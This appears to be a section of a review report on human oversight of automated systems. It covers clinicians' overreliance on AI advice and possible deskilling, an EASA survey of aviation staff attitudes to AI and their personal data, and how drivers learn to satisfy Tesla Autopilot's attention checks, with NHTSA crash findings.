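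Unlike the constant "Verify" prompt in Skitka's experiment, a light that changes colour with the case shows physicians which cases need closer checking. But the researchers had inserted the errors into one model's recommendations, so the other three had no particular reason to make the same mistakes. In ordinary use, models trained on similar texts may share an error, and the light would then be green for bad advice. Physicians would also be relying on other models to decide when to doubt the first.

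### When explanations are worth checking

In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2023), Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues offer a reason why explanations often disappoint. They argue that people weigh the effort of checking an explanation against the effort of doing the task themselves, and consider what they would gain from a correct answer. People use an explanation when it makes checking easier than solving the task alone, and otherwise tend to accept the advice or ignore the explanation. The researchers tested this by asking participants to find the exit of a maze with help from a simulated AI. Explanations reduced over-reliance when the maze was hard and the explanation was easy to check.

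Suppose a program warns that a patient has dangerously high potassium and explains that this morning's blood test measured 6.8 millimoles per litre. The doctor can open the laboratory result and confirm the number in seconds. If the result belongs to another patient, the doctor will probably notice.

A diagnostic program might report an 82% probability of heart failure because the X-ray resembles those of earlier patients, whose images the doctor cannot see. The doctor can test this claim only by diagnosing the patient independently, so the explanation saves no work. It may still make the doctor more willing to accept the answer, because any reason can be reassuring.

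*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review on medical education, likewise reports that people defer to AI more when its output is harder to verify. Sánchez uses the effort of checking to explain why AI has helped more in image-based screening than in open-ended diagnosis. During a colonoscopy, software can point out a possible polyp, and the doctor can look at that spot. Checking a language model's diagnosis takes much the same reasoning as making one. Sánchez presents this explanation as a hypothesis, since none of the trials in the review measured the effort of checking.

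The effort needed to check AI advice also depends on the reader's experience. The aneurysm software marked an exact location, so all the readers knew where to look. But some of the marked features were normal variations in the arteries that resemble an aneurysm. A very experienced reader could recognise these, while a beginner could examine the same spot and remain unsure. A hospital that introduces AI to make up for a shortage of specialists may therefore give its explanations to the staff least able to use them.

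Checking an explanation does not help if the explanation misrepresents how the system reached its answer. Many methods, including heat maps, produce only an approximate explanation after the model has made its prediction. Sánchez notes that small changes to the image can alter these explanations, and that different methods can give contradictory explanations of the same prediction. A doctor could confirm that a highlighted area looks abnormal without learning whether the model's diagnosis depended on it.

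Explanations also do little to prevent omission errors. If the software misses a tumour, it shows no mark or reason for the doctor to check. The doctor has to search the whole image, which is the work the software was supposed to reduce.

### Deciding before seeing the advice

Withholding an AI's advice until people have given their own answer is one way to make them think for themselves. Zana Buçinca and colleagues tested this in *To Trust or to Think* (2021), along with other designs that interrupt quick acceptance, such as making people wait for the advice. The task was to choose healthier ingredients for meals, and the participants were not doctors. These designs reduced over-reliance more than displaying explanations did, but participants gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance most.

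Staff who dislike such a system can get around it. A radiologist who finds the first step tedious can enter a careless guess, wait for the AI's answer and then change the guess. The hospital's records would show an independent judgement that the radiologist never made. Managers may also abandon an unpopular system before its benefits become visible.

Giving a sincere answer before seeing the AI's protects people against anchoring on the AI, but may cause them to anchor on their own answer. This is one possible explanation for why physicians gained little from GPT-4, even though it was more accurate than they were. In the earlier formula, deciding first could raise both the catch rate and the false override rate. If so, it would help most where the AI is wrong fairly often or where its mistakes are especially harmful.

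If a radiologist has to read every mammogram fully before seeing the AI's opinion, the software can hardly reduce the workload. A reasonable compromise would be to require an independent first answer only in a random sample of cases and in the categories where the AI is known to be weak. The sample would keep doctors in practice and show how often they change a correct answer to a wrong one after seeing the AI's opinion, which a hospital cannot learn from final diagnoses alone.

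### Colonoscopy without the AI

Doctors who use AI every day may become worse at working without it. Sánchez found only one study that measured this directly. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) examined colonoscopies at four centres in Poland that had introduced software to detect polyps. They measured the adenoma detection rate, the share of patients in whom the doctor finds at least one adenoma, a growth that can develop into cancer.

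The researchers looked only at procedures in which the doctor did not use AI. In the three months before the software arrived, the 19 experienced doctors found an adenoma in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%). In the three months afterwards, they did so in 145 of 648 patients (22.4%), a drop of 6 percentage points (confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). At face value, the doctors missed an adenoma they would previously have found in about one patient in 17.

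The study's design leaves other explanations for the decline open. The study did not randomly assign doctors to work with or without AI, and it had no comparison group of similar centres that never introduced it. Detection rates can vary with the season or follow a longer trend. The patients may also have differed, for example if doctors tended to use the software for those at higher risk and examined the others without it. The decline remained after statistical adjustment, but adjustment can account only for differences that the researchers recorded.

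Even if the AI caused the decline, the doctors may have searched less carefully because they had become used to a prompt, rather than because they had lost skill. A few weeks without the software might have restored the habit. Three months of data cannot show whether the decline would have lasted. The finding justifies a controlled study, but it is too weak to support a claim that AI makes doctors worse.

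Any loss of unaided detection also has to be weighed against the gains from using the software. In two randomised trials in Sánchez's review, AI raised the adenoma detection rate from 20.3% to 29.1% and from 40.4% to 54.8%, gains of about 9 and 14 points. If a clinic lost 6 points when the software was off, it would still find adenomas in more patients overall if it used the software in more than about 40% of procedures with the smaller gain, or 30% with the larger. This is only a rough guide because the calculation combines data from different hospitals and patients. It suggests that the loss would matter most to patients whose doctor normally uses AI but has to work without it, perhaps because of a fault or a move to another hospital.

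The NTSB's advice after the Asiana crash suggests regular practice without automation as a remedy. Pilots can do this in a simulator, but when a doctor practices by performing an unaided colonoscopy, a real patient goes without the software's help. Practice on recorded procedures would avoid this problem, but it could not exercise the manual part of the skill.

### How MASAI fits with the planted errors

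The best evidence for human–AI teams comes from MASAI, a Swedish trial of breast screening. It randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported reading or standard reading, in which two radiologists examine each mammogram. Sánchez reports the main results.

| Result | With AI | Standard reading |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers detected per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Cancers found between screening rounds, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
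| Share of cancers that screening detected (sensitivity) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of women without cancer correctly cleared (specificity) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The radiologists also had 44% less reading to do, which implies that most mammograms in the AI group had only one reader. The rate of cancers that appear between screening rounds is an important check, because radiologists missed some of these cancers at screening. This rate was no worse with AI, although the trial did not establish that it was better. The researchers did not measure overdiagnosis (the detection of cancers that would never have caused harm) or whether fewer women died of breast cancer.

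MASAI is much stronger evidence than the experiment by Dratsch and colleagues on whether this kind of AI support improves screening, because the women had real examinations with real consequences and far outnumbered the cases in any laboratory study. However, it does not measure the radiologists' catch rate. Screening in the AI group still missed about a fifth of cancers, and the totals do not show whether the AI had flagged some of them and a radiologist had dismissed the warning, or whether both had missed them.

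Clinicians can get good overall results with AI advice even if they are poor at detecting its errors, because the overall result depends on how often the errors occur. The table below illustrates this by combining, in different proportions, the gain that Jabbour and colleagues measured with standard advice and the loss they measured with biased advice. The calculation assumes that clinicians would react the same way whatever the proportion.

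| Share of cases with biased advice | Change in accuracy without heat maps | Change in accuracy with heat maps |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
| 5% | +2.2 points | +3.7 points |
| 20% | +0.1 points | +1.7 points |
| 50% | −4.2 points | −2.4 points |

The clinicians are equally easy to mislead in every row. A trial would show that AI helps them when the advice is biased in 5% of cases and harms them when it is biased in 50%. Laboratory studies include many AI errors because researchers need enough of them to measure how clinicians respond. In ordinary use, a good system makes few errors, and its help with the remaining cases can outweigh the harm.

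The assumption that people behave the same way at every error rate is doubtful. If people check less when errors are rare, each error would do more damage than the table implies. If frequent errors make them distrust the system, they would be less likely to follow bad advice but would also reject some good advice.

A good average can also hide harm to a particular group. If 5% of a hospital's patients are over 80 and the AI overestimates their risk of pneumonia, accuracy across the hospital would still rise by about 2 points, judging by the first column, but accuracy for those patients would fall by about 11. The hospital would discover the fall only if it reported results separately by age.

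Doctors cannot detect some AI failures from individual cases. Hundreds of US hospitals used the Epic Sepsis Model, which warns of sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, before anyone had independently evaluated it. Researchers who tested it on 38,455 hospital stays found that it missed two-thirds of sepsis cases and that about 88% of its alerts were false. A doctor who sees one alert at a time cannot work out either figure. That takes someone with access to the outcomes of many patients, including those for whom the system raised no alert.

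## What aviation staff and passengers say about AI and their data

Individual overseers can't see some failures, and finding these takes records of many cases and often of the people who handled them. In aviation, those records could include a pilot's heartbeat, a controller's voice or the hours a crew member spends caring for a child. EASA asked aviation professionals how they would feel about AI systems that used such data, and about others that took over parts of their work. *Ethics for AI in Aviation* (Berlenga, 2025) reports their answers. EASA intends to use them in developing its AI rules, the first draft of which came out in November 2025, according to AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*.

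### The respondents and the scenarios

EASA sent the questionnaire to its AI community and publicised it online for three weeks, closing it in January 2024. Respondents had to work in aviation and either work with AI or have a job affected by it. EASA received 231 valid responses. About four-fifths of respondents were men, 78% had more than ten years' experience and 76% worked directly with AI. Berlenga does not state how many were pilots or air traffic controllers, although respondents had to imagine being one or the other in six of the eight scenarios.

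The 231 respondents chose to take part, so the percentages cannot be generalised to all aviation staff. EASA's AI community probably includes many people who like the technology, but people who fear it also have a strong reason to answer, so the direction of any bias is unclear. In *Ethical Concerns of Aviation Professionals Towards AI-Based Systems*, Berlenga, Chambel and Curral (2025) fairly describe their work on the same scenarios as exploratory.

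Respondents rated each of the eight scenarios from 1 to 7 for comfort (feeling relaxed about the situation), trust (believing that something was safe and reliable) and acceptance (being able to approve of it). The average ratings were 4.58 for comfort, 4.34 for acceptance and 4.28 for trust.

| Scenario | Comfort | Trust | Acceptance | What the trust question was about |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI reads a lone pilot's body signals | 4.22 | 3.86 | 4.47 | Whether the data stays private |
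| AI starts a go-around by itself | 4.63 | 4.50 | 4.27 | Whether the AI is as safe as manual flying |
| AI inspects an aircraft's structure | 4.63 | 4.19 | 4.28 | Whether its result is sound enough to act on |
| AI allocates airport gates | 5.17 | 4.67 | 4.82 | Whether it treats airlines fairly |
| AI assigns crew using family data | 4.82 | 4.68 | 4.20 | Whether it recognises a person's constraints |
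| AI checks radio speech for misunderstandings | 4.89 | 4.11 | 4.30 | Whether the data stays private and free from misuse |
| A controller takes over after an AI failure | 3.52 | 3.69 | 3.65 | The respondent's own skills |
| A digital controller joins the team | 4.78 | 4.59 | 4.78 | Whether the AI is as safe as a human |

The trust average means little because it combines answers about privacy, safety, fairness and the respondent's own ability, as the last column shows. The two questions about data privacy received the lowest trust ratings, apart from the scenario about respondents' own skills. A majority (56%) trusted a digital controller to be as safe as a human one, but only 37% trusted that a pilot's body data would stay private. Keeping data private depends mostly on the organisation that holds it, so at least part of this distrust seems to be directed at employers.

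The midpoint of the 1 to 7 scale is 4, which was also the neutral answer on the questionnaire, but Berlenga treats 3.5 as the midpoint. All 24 averages in the table look favourable when compared with 3.5, but four are unfavourable when compared with 4: trust in the privacy of pilot data and all three ratings for taking over after an AI failure. The overall average of 4.4 is less than half a point above neutral. EASA's press release (2025) described this average as the respondents' acceptance of AI, but it combines all three types of rating.

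The respondents' individual answers suggest that most had an opinion but disagreed with one another, although Berlenga also concludes from the middling averages that they had no clear opinion. When they rated their comfort with pilot monitoring, only 12.5% gave the neutral answer. The other six answers each drew between 12.5% and 18%, including 13% who were not at all comfortable and 18% who were totally comfortable.

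### Monitoring a lone pilot

In the first scenario, an airline has replaced the second pilot with an AI system on the ground. The system monitors the remaining pilot's heart, breathing, brain activity, skin conductance, body temperature and eye movements to determine when to help. EASA's description mentions anonymisation, but the system must link these signals to a particular pilot to help that pilot. The airline could therefore remove names only from copies kept for later analysis.

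Of those who rated their acceptance, 52% were inclined to accept this monitoring and 35% were not. On privacy, 37% trusted that the data would remain confidential and 44% did not. Since 95 people accepted the monitoring and 64 trusted the data to stay private, at least 31 accepted it without expressing that trust. They may have thought that the safety benefit outweighed the risk, or that an airline would not give them a choice. In either case, pilots' acceptance of monitoring would not show that their airline had dealt with their concerns about privacy.

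A quarter of the respondents (57 of 231) skipped the question about privacy, more than skipped any other rating in the survey. The 37% who trusted the airline with the data is therefore a rough figure even for this group. It would have been 52% if everyone who skipped the question had trusted the airline, and 28% if none of them had.

EASA asked everyone who gave an acceptance rating of 1, 2 or 3 what would change their mind and what other ethical concerns they had. Berlenga divided their answers for all eight scenarios into 2,395 items, of which 580 (24%) were about pilot monitoring. This was by far the most for any scenario, but at most 64 people wrote them, or about nine items each, compared with three to five each in the other scenarios. Monitoring may have provoked stronger feelings, but it was also the first scenario, and people tend to write less as a long questionnaire goes on.

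In the slide presentation *The ethics of Artificial Intelligence in Aviation*, Waller, an EASA representative, calls the items "reasons for not accepting AI in Aviation". Many are closer to conditions for accepting it, because one of the two questions asked for such conditions. On pilot data, 57 items were requests for an assurance that the airline would use the data for good purposes and 39 were requests for data protection, while only 18 were objections to sharing the data at all. There were also 46 items about personal invasion and 40 about effects on careers. One respondent compared the monitoring to being stripped and photographed. Another predicted that it would fail at once if pilots knew that their employer could use the data against them.

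Some of the opposition had little to do with data, because the scenario also removed the second pilot and some respondents wanted two humans in the cockpit with or without AI monitoring. The 35% who refused may therefore include people who would accept monitoring on a flight with a normal crew. EASA could have separated the two objections by giving half of the respondents a version that kept the second pilot.

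Pilots' experience of reporting fatigue suggests why they might want to know who will see their data. iefimerida's *Έρευνα* describes a European Cockpit Association survey of nearly 7,200 pilots. Half admitted that in the previous three months they had flown when they should have reported being too tired. Almost half feared consequences from management if they reported fatigue, and only 11.9% trusted their airline's reporting system. The figures are self-reported, were collected by an organisation that campaigns on pilots' behalf, and do not concern AI.

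The fatigue survey supports arguments both for and against monitoring. Sensors could detect tiredness that pilots now hide. But pilots who hide it because they fear their managers would have the same reason to oppose or evade the sensors. An airline might reduce that fear by giving the data to a medical service that has no say in promotion or discipline, but not if the service had to report every tired pilot to management.

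### Voices and family life

Another scenario involved an AI system that monitors radio conversations between pilots and controllers. When it detects a misunderstanding, it makes both of them confirm what they meant. It misinterprets some voices more often than others, including those of some non-native English speakers, so one controller might be interrupted often while a colleague isn't interrupted for weeks.

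Most respondents (62%) were comfortable with an AI listening to them. Radio calls are already audible to everyone on the frequency, which may explain why this felt less intrusive than sensors on the body. Only 45% were inclined to accept the system, 29% were not, and 26% had no opinion. The acceptance question asked about a system that "performs differently depending on individual characteristics", so the lower figure probably reflects concern about unequal treatment more than about listening. In the written answers, 34 items were about fairness or discrimination and 10 were about the misuse of data, which supports this reading.

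Unequal performance can create misleading data. If an employer counted interruptions, a controller with an unfamiliar accent would appear to make more mistakes, even though the mistakes were the AI's. Frequent false alarms could also lead that controller to confirm every message without thinking, which would make the system less useful to them than to controllers it rarely interrupts.

In the crew-assignment scenario, pilots have voluntarily told their airline about family care, medical appointments and free-time preferences. The airline then introduces an AI system that uses this information to model each pilot's social life, predict how willing each pilot is to accept changes, and draw up the roster without human involvement. Again, 62% of respondents were comfortable with an AI system drawing up their roster, but when EASA asked about the use of their personal data, acceptance fell to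 45%, and 38% refused.

A slightly larger share refused this than refused pilot monitoring, even though brain activity might seem more private than a preference for free weekends. The difference of three percentage points is too small to establish that people mind one more than the other, but it suggests that they do not judge data only by how intimate it is. Body signals in a cockpit are obviously connected with safety, whereas a model of someone's family life mainly helps the airline fill its roster. The pilots had also given the information for one purpose, and the airline was now using it to predict their behaviour.

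In the scenario, the employer confirms that it will store the data securely. Secure storage protects the data from outsiders, but several respondents objected to the employer having it at all. Their suggestions included giving the airline only the times when a pilot is available. This is a form of data minimisation, because the airline could still plan around a child's school hours or a hospital appointment without knowing about either.

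### Taking over from a failed system

The lowest-rated scenario is set in 2035. An AI system separates aircraft over several European countries, and the controllers supervising it have to intervene about once a year, always over something minor. They practise in a simulator every three months. A cyberattack then disables the system during heavy traffic, and the controllers have to take over.

Respondents rated their comfort with their own skills in this situation at 3.52. (Berlenga's summary gives 3.62, which is the average of all three ratings.) About 53% were uncomfortable and 32% were comfortable. In their written comments, they asked for regular manual practice, often in live traffic, because they doubted that occasional training would be enough. This agrees with Bainbridge's argument about operators who lose the skills they need for an emergency, but the respondents were predicting a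 loss of skill that nobody measured. Those who had never been controllers may also have given low ratings because they do not know how to control traffic.

In the other scenarios, a low acceptance rating meant that the respondent rejected a use of AI. Here, EASA asked whether respondents accepted that they were ready to work without it. The 101 people who gave low ratings may therefore include some who liked the AI system but doubted their own ability.

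This affects the survey's best-known result. Berlenga writes that two-thirds of respondents refused at least one scenario, and CAPA's *EASA opens consultation on artificial intelligence concept paper* reports this as 66.7%. The report's own count is 171 of 231 (74%), which includes people whose only low rating was for the scenario about being ready to work without AI. Leaving that scenario out, the number who rejected at least one use of AI could be anywhere from 74 (32%), the number who refused the crew-assignment system, to 171 (74%). The published totals are not detailed enough to narrow this range.

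### Who should answer for the machine

Respondents were sometimes more willing to trust an AI system's safety than to give it control. In one scenario, an AI system starts a go-around by itself when it predicts that a landing will become unsafe, and the pilots can override it. While 59% of respondents trusted the system to be at least as safe as manual flying, only 50% were inclined to accept it.

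In 49 of the written items, respondents asked for human oversight, even though the pilots in this scenario could override the AI. Some apparently wanted the AI to wait for the pilot's decision, because an override only lets the pilot undo what the AI has already begun. Another 35 items concerned accountability. Respondents wanted to know, for example, who would be to blame if an unnecessary go-around caused an accident.

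In the maintenance scenario, a drone scans an aircraft made of a new material, and an AI system rates each part green, amber or red. The engineer inspects only the amber parts by hand but has to sign that the whole aircraft is airworthy. Existing inspection methods do not work on the new material, so the engineer has no independent way to check a green rating. In Sterz and colleagues' terms, the engineer has causal power, because they can refuse to sign, but poor epistemic access. One respondent wrote that "the meaning of my sign-off must be very clearly defined", and proposed certifying that the automated check had taken place but not that its result was right. Signing that would be more honest, but someone else would then have to vouch for the result.

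EASA asked directly about blame in its last scenario. A digital controller detects and resolves conflicts, while a human planner coordinates traffic into and out of the sector. The digital controller fails, and two aircraft come too close without further consequences. Respondents chose one party to hold responsible and one to hold accountable.

| Party | Responsible | Accountable |
|---|---|---|
| Air traffic service that deployed the system | 34.2% | 39.0% |
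| Designer of the system | 22.9% | 13.0% |
| Manufacturer of the system | 14.7% | 15.2% |
| Authority that approved or oversees it | 15.6% | 27.3% |
| Human planner, the end user | 12.6% | 5.6% |

Berlenga emphasises that respondents named the deploying organisation most often and the end user least often. On responsibility, the deployer's lead depends on EASA having listed the designer and the manufacturer as separate options. Together, these two roughly correspond to what the AI Act calls the provider, and they received 38% of the answers, more than the deployer. On accountability, the deployer led even when the two are combined.

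The two questions differed only in using "responsible" or "accountable", which many people treat as synonyms. The respondents evidently distinguished between them, because the authority's share rose by almost 12 percentage points in the question about accountability. Perhaps they took responsibility to mean causing the failure and accountability to mean having to answer for it.

The low figures for the human planner do not show how people would judge an overseer who misses a machine's error, because the planner's job was to coordinate traffic and the digital controller resolved conflicts by itself. It is more surprising that 29 people still held the planner responsible. To test attitudes towards oversight, EASA would have to describe a controller whose job was to watch the AI and who had enough time to correct it.

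Almost all respondents (98%) wanted rules on accountability, and 93% wanted rules on monitoring pilots' body signals. Support was lowest for gate allocation, at 81%. With majorities this large, the demand for rules is probably genuine, but the survey was likely to find support because a regulator was asking people who follow its work, about 17% of whom worked for national aviation authorities. The question also offered only "yes" and "no", so the results don't show whether respondents would still want rules that delayed a useful system.

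### Passengers and AI in flight operations

There is less evidence about passengers. *Passenger perceptions of Artificial Intelligence in airline operations* (2025) reports a survey of 320 airline passengers in Spain. They strongly supported using AI to optimise flight operations, reduce delays and improve security procedures, but were much more sceptical about AI replacing pilots or rerouting flights automatically. Younger people and frequent travellers had more confidence in AI than older people did.

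These passengers seem to have distinguished between AI that helps the crew and AI that makes the decision. Aviation staff seem somewhat more open to the latter, since 58% of EASA's respondents were inclined to accept a digital controller that would give instructions to pilots. The surveys asked different questions, so the comparison is loose. Staff may also find a digital controller less alarming because they know more about the checks around it, or because they are used to automation that passengers never see.

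EASA has promised a survey of the general public, which could allow a better comparison. Money.ro's *Putem avea încredere în zborurile de pasageri asistate de inteligența artificială?* reports that the agency was preparing it for 2026. EASA's *Ethics for Artificial Intelligence in Aviation*, the web page for the staff survey, still describes the public survey as planned, and there was no sign of published results as of late October 2026.

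According to Money.ro, the public survey will cover automatic drone landings, air traffic planning before flights, predictive maintenance, aircraft that taxi by themselves and the planning of airport operations, including gate allocation. Only maintenance and gate allocation resemble scenarios that EASA gave to staff. None of the five involves monitoring pilots or having AI take over the flying from a pilot on board, so the survey will not show whether passengers would want an airline to read a pilot's brain signals for their safety, a question on which their interests and the pilot's may conflict.

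### Attitudes and behaviour

What people say about their data is a poor guide to what they do with it. In a 2026 IATA survey of passengers, 78% were willing to share biometric data to avoid repeatedly showing their documents, while 59% worried about data breaches, according to Nairametrics' *IATA* (2026). If both figures cover all respondents, at least 37% were both willing and worried. ABC Color's *Casi la mitad de los pasajeros en líneas aéreas* (2026) adds that North Americans reported both the most use of biometrics and the most concern about leaks. Capital's *Schimbări în modul în care călătorim cu avionul* (2026) reports that Europeans were less willing than average to share biometric data and also less likely to have used it, so willingness and use sometimes match. But a passenger may use a face-recognition gate because the queue is shorter, so using it does not show that they trust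 the airport with their facial data.

Attitudes are also a poor guide to how well someone will oversee a machine. The pilots in the engine-fire experiment acted against their own stated standard, and Skitka's students relied heavily on an aid that they underrated. Trust ratings, including the low ones in EASA's survey, therefore do not show whether professionals would check an AI system carefully or obey it blindly.

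Attitudes can also change with experience. In a 2021 study of air taxis, EASA warned that public opinion might shift once people encountered real operations. Pilots' views of monitoring could shift too. They might stop noticing the sensors, as some drivers may with the cameras already used to monitor them, or they might become more hostile after the first disciplinary case that relied on the data.

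An airline could learn more from a voluntary trial on ordinary two-pilot flights. It could randomly offer pilots a version in which either the airline or an independent medical service holds their data. If many more pilots joined and stayed when the medical service held the data, that would show that control of the data matters to them in practice. If equally few joined either version, the airline would have to look for another objection, such as the sensors or the suspicion that monitoring is a first step towards removing the second pilot.

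## Cameras that check whether drivers supervise driving automation

Many car drivers are already monitored in the way that EASA's respondents had to imagine. Their cars have partial driving automation, such as Tesla's Autopilot, Cadillac's Super Cruise or Volvo's Pilot Assist. These systems steer, brake and accelerate while the driver watches the road and takes over when the system cannot handle a situation. The driver oversees the automation, usually with far less training than a pilot or an air traffic controller. Because drivers often stop watching the road, the car also monitors them.

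### How a car judges attention

Cars cannot observe attention directly, so manufacturers measure behaviour that usually goes with it. *Finding windows of opportunity* (Mueller, Gershon and colleagues, 2024) describes sensors in the steering wheel and cameras that track the driver's head or eyes. Each method misses different kinds of inattention.

| Method | What it detects | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
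| Torque sensor | Small turning movements of the wheel | A driver who nudges the wheel while reading a phone |
| Touch sensor | Contact with the wheel | A driver who holds the wheel but looks elsewhere |
| Head-tracking camera | Where the face points | Eyes that look down while the head stays up |
| Eye-tracking camera | Where the eyes point | A driver who looks at the road while thinking about something else |

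Even a perfect camera could not confirm that drivers take in what they look at. In the automation experiments described earlier, some people looked straight at a reading without registering it.

When a car detects inattention, it usually warns the driver in stages. Mueller and colleagues studied the 2020 Tesla Model 3, whose Autopilot then relied only on a torque sensor. Its warnings began with a silent message, a small picture of hands on a wheel and a flashing blue light. If the driver did not respond, usually within about 15 seconds, the picture turned red and a tone sounded, then two tones. Finally, the car sounded a continuous tone, slowed down and locked the driver out of automatic steering for the rest of the trip. The driver could stop the warnings before this final stage by nudging the wheel or turning a dial on it.

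The torque sensor produced both false alerts and false confirmations that drivers were holding the wheel. In about half of the initial alerts for which video showed the driver's hands, at least one hand was already on the wheel but was not moving it enough. In 126 of 3,858 alerts, drivers satisfied the sensor with a knee or another body part.

Cameras can catch some drivers who are not supervising the automation. According to Fleet Management Weekly's *IIHS many people treat partially automated vehicles as self driving*, Super Cruise uses a camera to check that drivers are looking at the road, which lets them take their hands off the wheel for long periods, and Autopilot has used a camera since 2021. But darkness and sunglasses can hide a driver's eyes. Even trained staff reviewing Mueller and colleagues' video could not tell where the driver was looking in about a third of the initial alerts.

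### What NHTSA found in 956 crashes

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates vehicle safety in the United States, began investigating Autopilot in 2021 after crashes involving emergency vehicles. A year later, it widened the inquiry to examine whether Autopilot undermined drivers' supervision.

NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) covers 956 crashes in which someone had initially alleged that Autopilot was in use. Investigators set aside 377 because another vehicle was at fault, Autopilot was not fully engaged or had nothing to do with the crash, or the evidence was inconclusive. In 211 of the others, the front of the Tesla struck a vehicle, person or object in its path, and 14 people died in these crashes.

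For 109 frontal crashes, investigators could work out how long an attentive driver could have seen the hazard. In 59 of them (54%), it was visible for at least five seconds. In 82% of the 135 crashes with usable data on the driver's response, the driver had satisfied Autopilot's attention checks but braked less than a second before impact or not at all.

The review is good evidence of how oversight failed, but not of how often it failed. Its data leave out crashes that attentive drivers prevented, so they can't be used to calculate the share of the automation's errors that drivers caught. They don't give a reliable crash rate either, because Tesla receives automatic reports mainly of crashes that set off airbags or similar devices, and airbags inflate in only 18% of the crashes that US police report.

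In another 55 crashes, which resemble Asiana 214, the driver had apparently turned the wheel enough to switch off automatic steering without realising it, while the cruise control kept the car moving. In 43 of these, the car crashed less than five seconds later. A driver who believes the car is still steering has little chance of correcting the mistake in that time.

NHTSA compared Autopilot with rival systems and called it an industry outlier because it combined weak attention checks with few restrictions on where and how people could use it. Autopilot also resisted the driver's steering and switched off automatic steering when the driver persisted. The other systems NHTSA tested paused automatic steering and then resumed it, which made it easier for drivers to stay involved.

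NHTSA was also concerned that the name "Autopilot" suggested the driver was not in control and could lead people to overestimate the system, whereas rivals used words such as "assist". A survey of 600 users by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research organisation, only partly supports this argument. Carrier Management reports that 42% of Autopilot users were comfortable treating their car as fully self-driving, compared with 12% of ProPILOT Assist users at Nissan. But the figure was 53% for Super Cruise, a name that suggests less automation than "Autopilot". Being allowed to drive hands-free may shape people's beliefs about a system more than its name does.

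The NTSB, which investigates road crashes as well as aircraft accidents, had warned about the same weakness years earlier. After a fatal Autopilot crash in Florida in 2016, it concluded that steering torque was a poor measure of a driver's engagement, because someone can touch the wheel without looking at the road. *Rinse and repeat* (Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues, 2024) cites three NTSB reports from 2017 to 2020 as evidence that inattention played a major part in several fatal crashes involving partial automation.

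### The recall and the continuing investigations

Tesla recalled about two million cars in December 2023, after two months of meetings with NHTSA. It accepted that Autopilot's controls might not be enough to prevent misuse. According to the recall report quoted by Teslarati, a software update made alerts more prominent, added checks when drivers used automatic steering away from motorways, and suspended the feature for drivers who repeatedly failed to pay attention.

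NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026) shows that 2,007,492 of the 2,031,220 recalled vehicles, almost 99%, had the update by the end of 2025. This figure measures only how many vehicles received the update. In April 2024, NHTSA had opened a second inquiry into whether the update worked.

One reason for the inquiry was that at least 20 cars with the update had crashed, according to PropertyCasualty360's *NHTSA questions if Tesla recall fixed Autopilot faults* (2024). With two million cars on the road, that count alone is weak evidence of whether the update reduced the risk. NHTSA's own test, which is more informative, found no difference between the old and new software in when the warnings began with the cabin camera covered. ABC 17 News' *Safety regulator probing whether Tesla's recall of 2 million vehicles with Autopilot* reports that owners had to opt in to part of the remedy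 and could easily reverse it. Drivers who want to avoid the checks are the least likely to opt in.

Regulators have since turned to Tesla's more capable system, Full Self-Driving, which also requires constant supervision and now has "(Supervised)" in its name. In March 2026, NHTSA escalated an investigation covering 3.2 million cars, according to Associated Press' *Tesla faces wider probe of self-driving feature* (2026). The agency was examining nine crashes in which the software failed to alert drivers quickly in fog or other poor conditions because the cameras had not detected the hazard. A driver who waits for that alert depends on the system to detect its own failure, as does an air traffic controller who relies on DIRC to hand back difficult cases.

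In September 2026, the US congressman Raja Krishnamoorthi asked whether NHTSA had tested Tesla's safeguards with the cabin camera blocked, or with drivers in sunglasses or hats. Claims Journal's *House Democrat Urges US Action Over Sleeping Tesla Drivers* (2026) reports that he cited 43 videos, 17 of them from 2026, collected by NBC News, that appear to show people asleep in moving Teslas. People post such videos because they are striking, so their number is not a measure of how common the behaviour is. If the videos are genuine, though, the monitoring failed to keep those drivers awake.

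*Lawmaker demands federal action after 43 Tesla drivers were filmed asleep* (Popa, 2026) reports that Europe had already approved Full Self-Driving by then, based on a safety file that Tesla asked to keep sealed. If the file stays sealed, independent researchers cannot check what it contains about driver monitoring.

### Drivers who learn the warnings

Mueller and colleagues, from IIHS and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), followed 14 people who had never used partial automation. Each drove a Model 3 for a month after about 90 minutes of training. The drivers covered a total of 12,161 miles with Autopilot and received an alert about every three miles. The team estimated how the alert rates changed.

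| Week | Initial alerts per 1,000 miles | Escalated alerts per 1,000 miles | Lockouts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 262 | 4.2 | 9 |
| 2 | 284 | 2.5 | 4 |
| 3 | 328 | 2.1 | 2 |
| 4 | 331 | 1.5 | 1 |

The rate of escalated alerts fell by 64% (confidence interval 23% to 83%), so the drivers learned to respond before the warnings became serious. But the rate of initial alerts rose by 26%, and the drivers' behaviour around them got worse. From the first week to the fourth, the share of time with no hands on the wheel rose by 33 percentage points. The share of time spent looking away from both the road and the display rose by 9 points, as did the share spent on activities unrelated to driving. Drivers also took their hands off the wheel about a second sooner after an alert ended.

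The 26% rise probably understates the change. In the first week, drivers already had a hand on the wheel when 80% of alerts began, so most alerts were close to false alarms. By the fourth week, the share had fallen to 43%. Combining these shares with the rates in the table suggests that alerts to drivers with both hands off the wheel rose from roughly 50 to 190 per 1,000 miles. This estimate is rough because the shares come only from alerts with usable video.

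In IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* (2024), IIHS president David Harkey said that if people learn that "paying attention means nudging the steering wheel every few seconds", that is what they will do. The alert could also draw their eyes away from the road. Drivers looked at the road 77% of the time just before an initial alert and 56% during it, because many turned to the central display to read the message.

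It is hard to tell whether these drivers were safer at the end of the month. Several short lapses may be less dangerous than one long one, but frequent lapses can leave little useful attention between them. The researchers analysed only the alerts and the ten seconds on either side, so attention over whole journeys may have changed differently. The study also had no comparison group without warnings. One driver accounted for 12 of the 16 lockouts, which suggests lockout matters mainly for a few persistent offenders.

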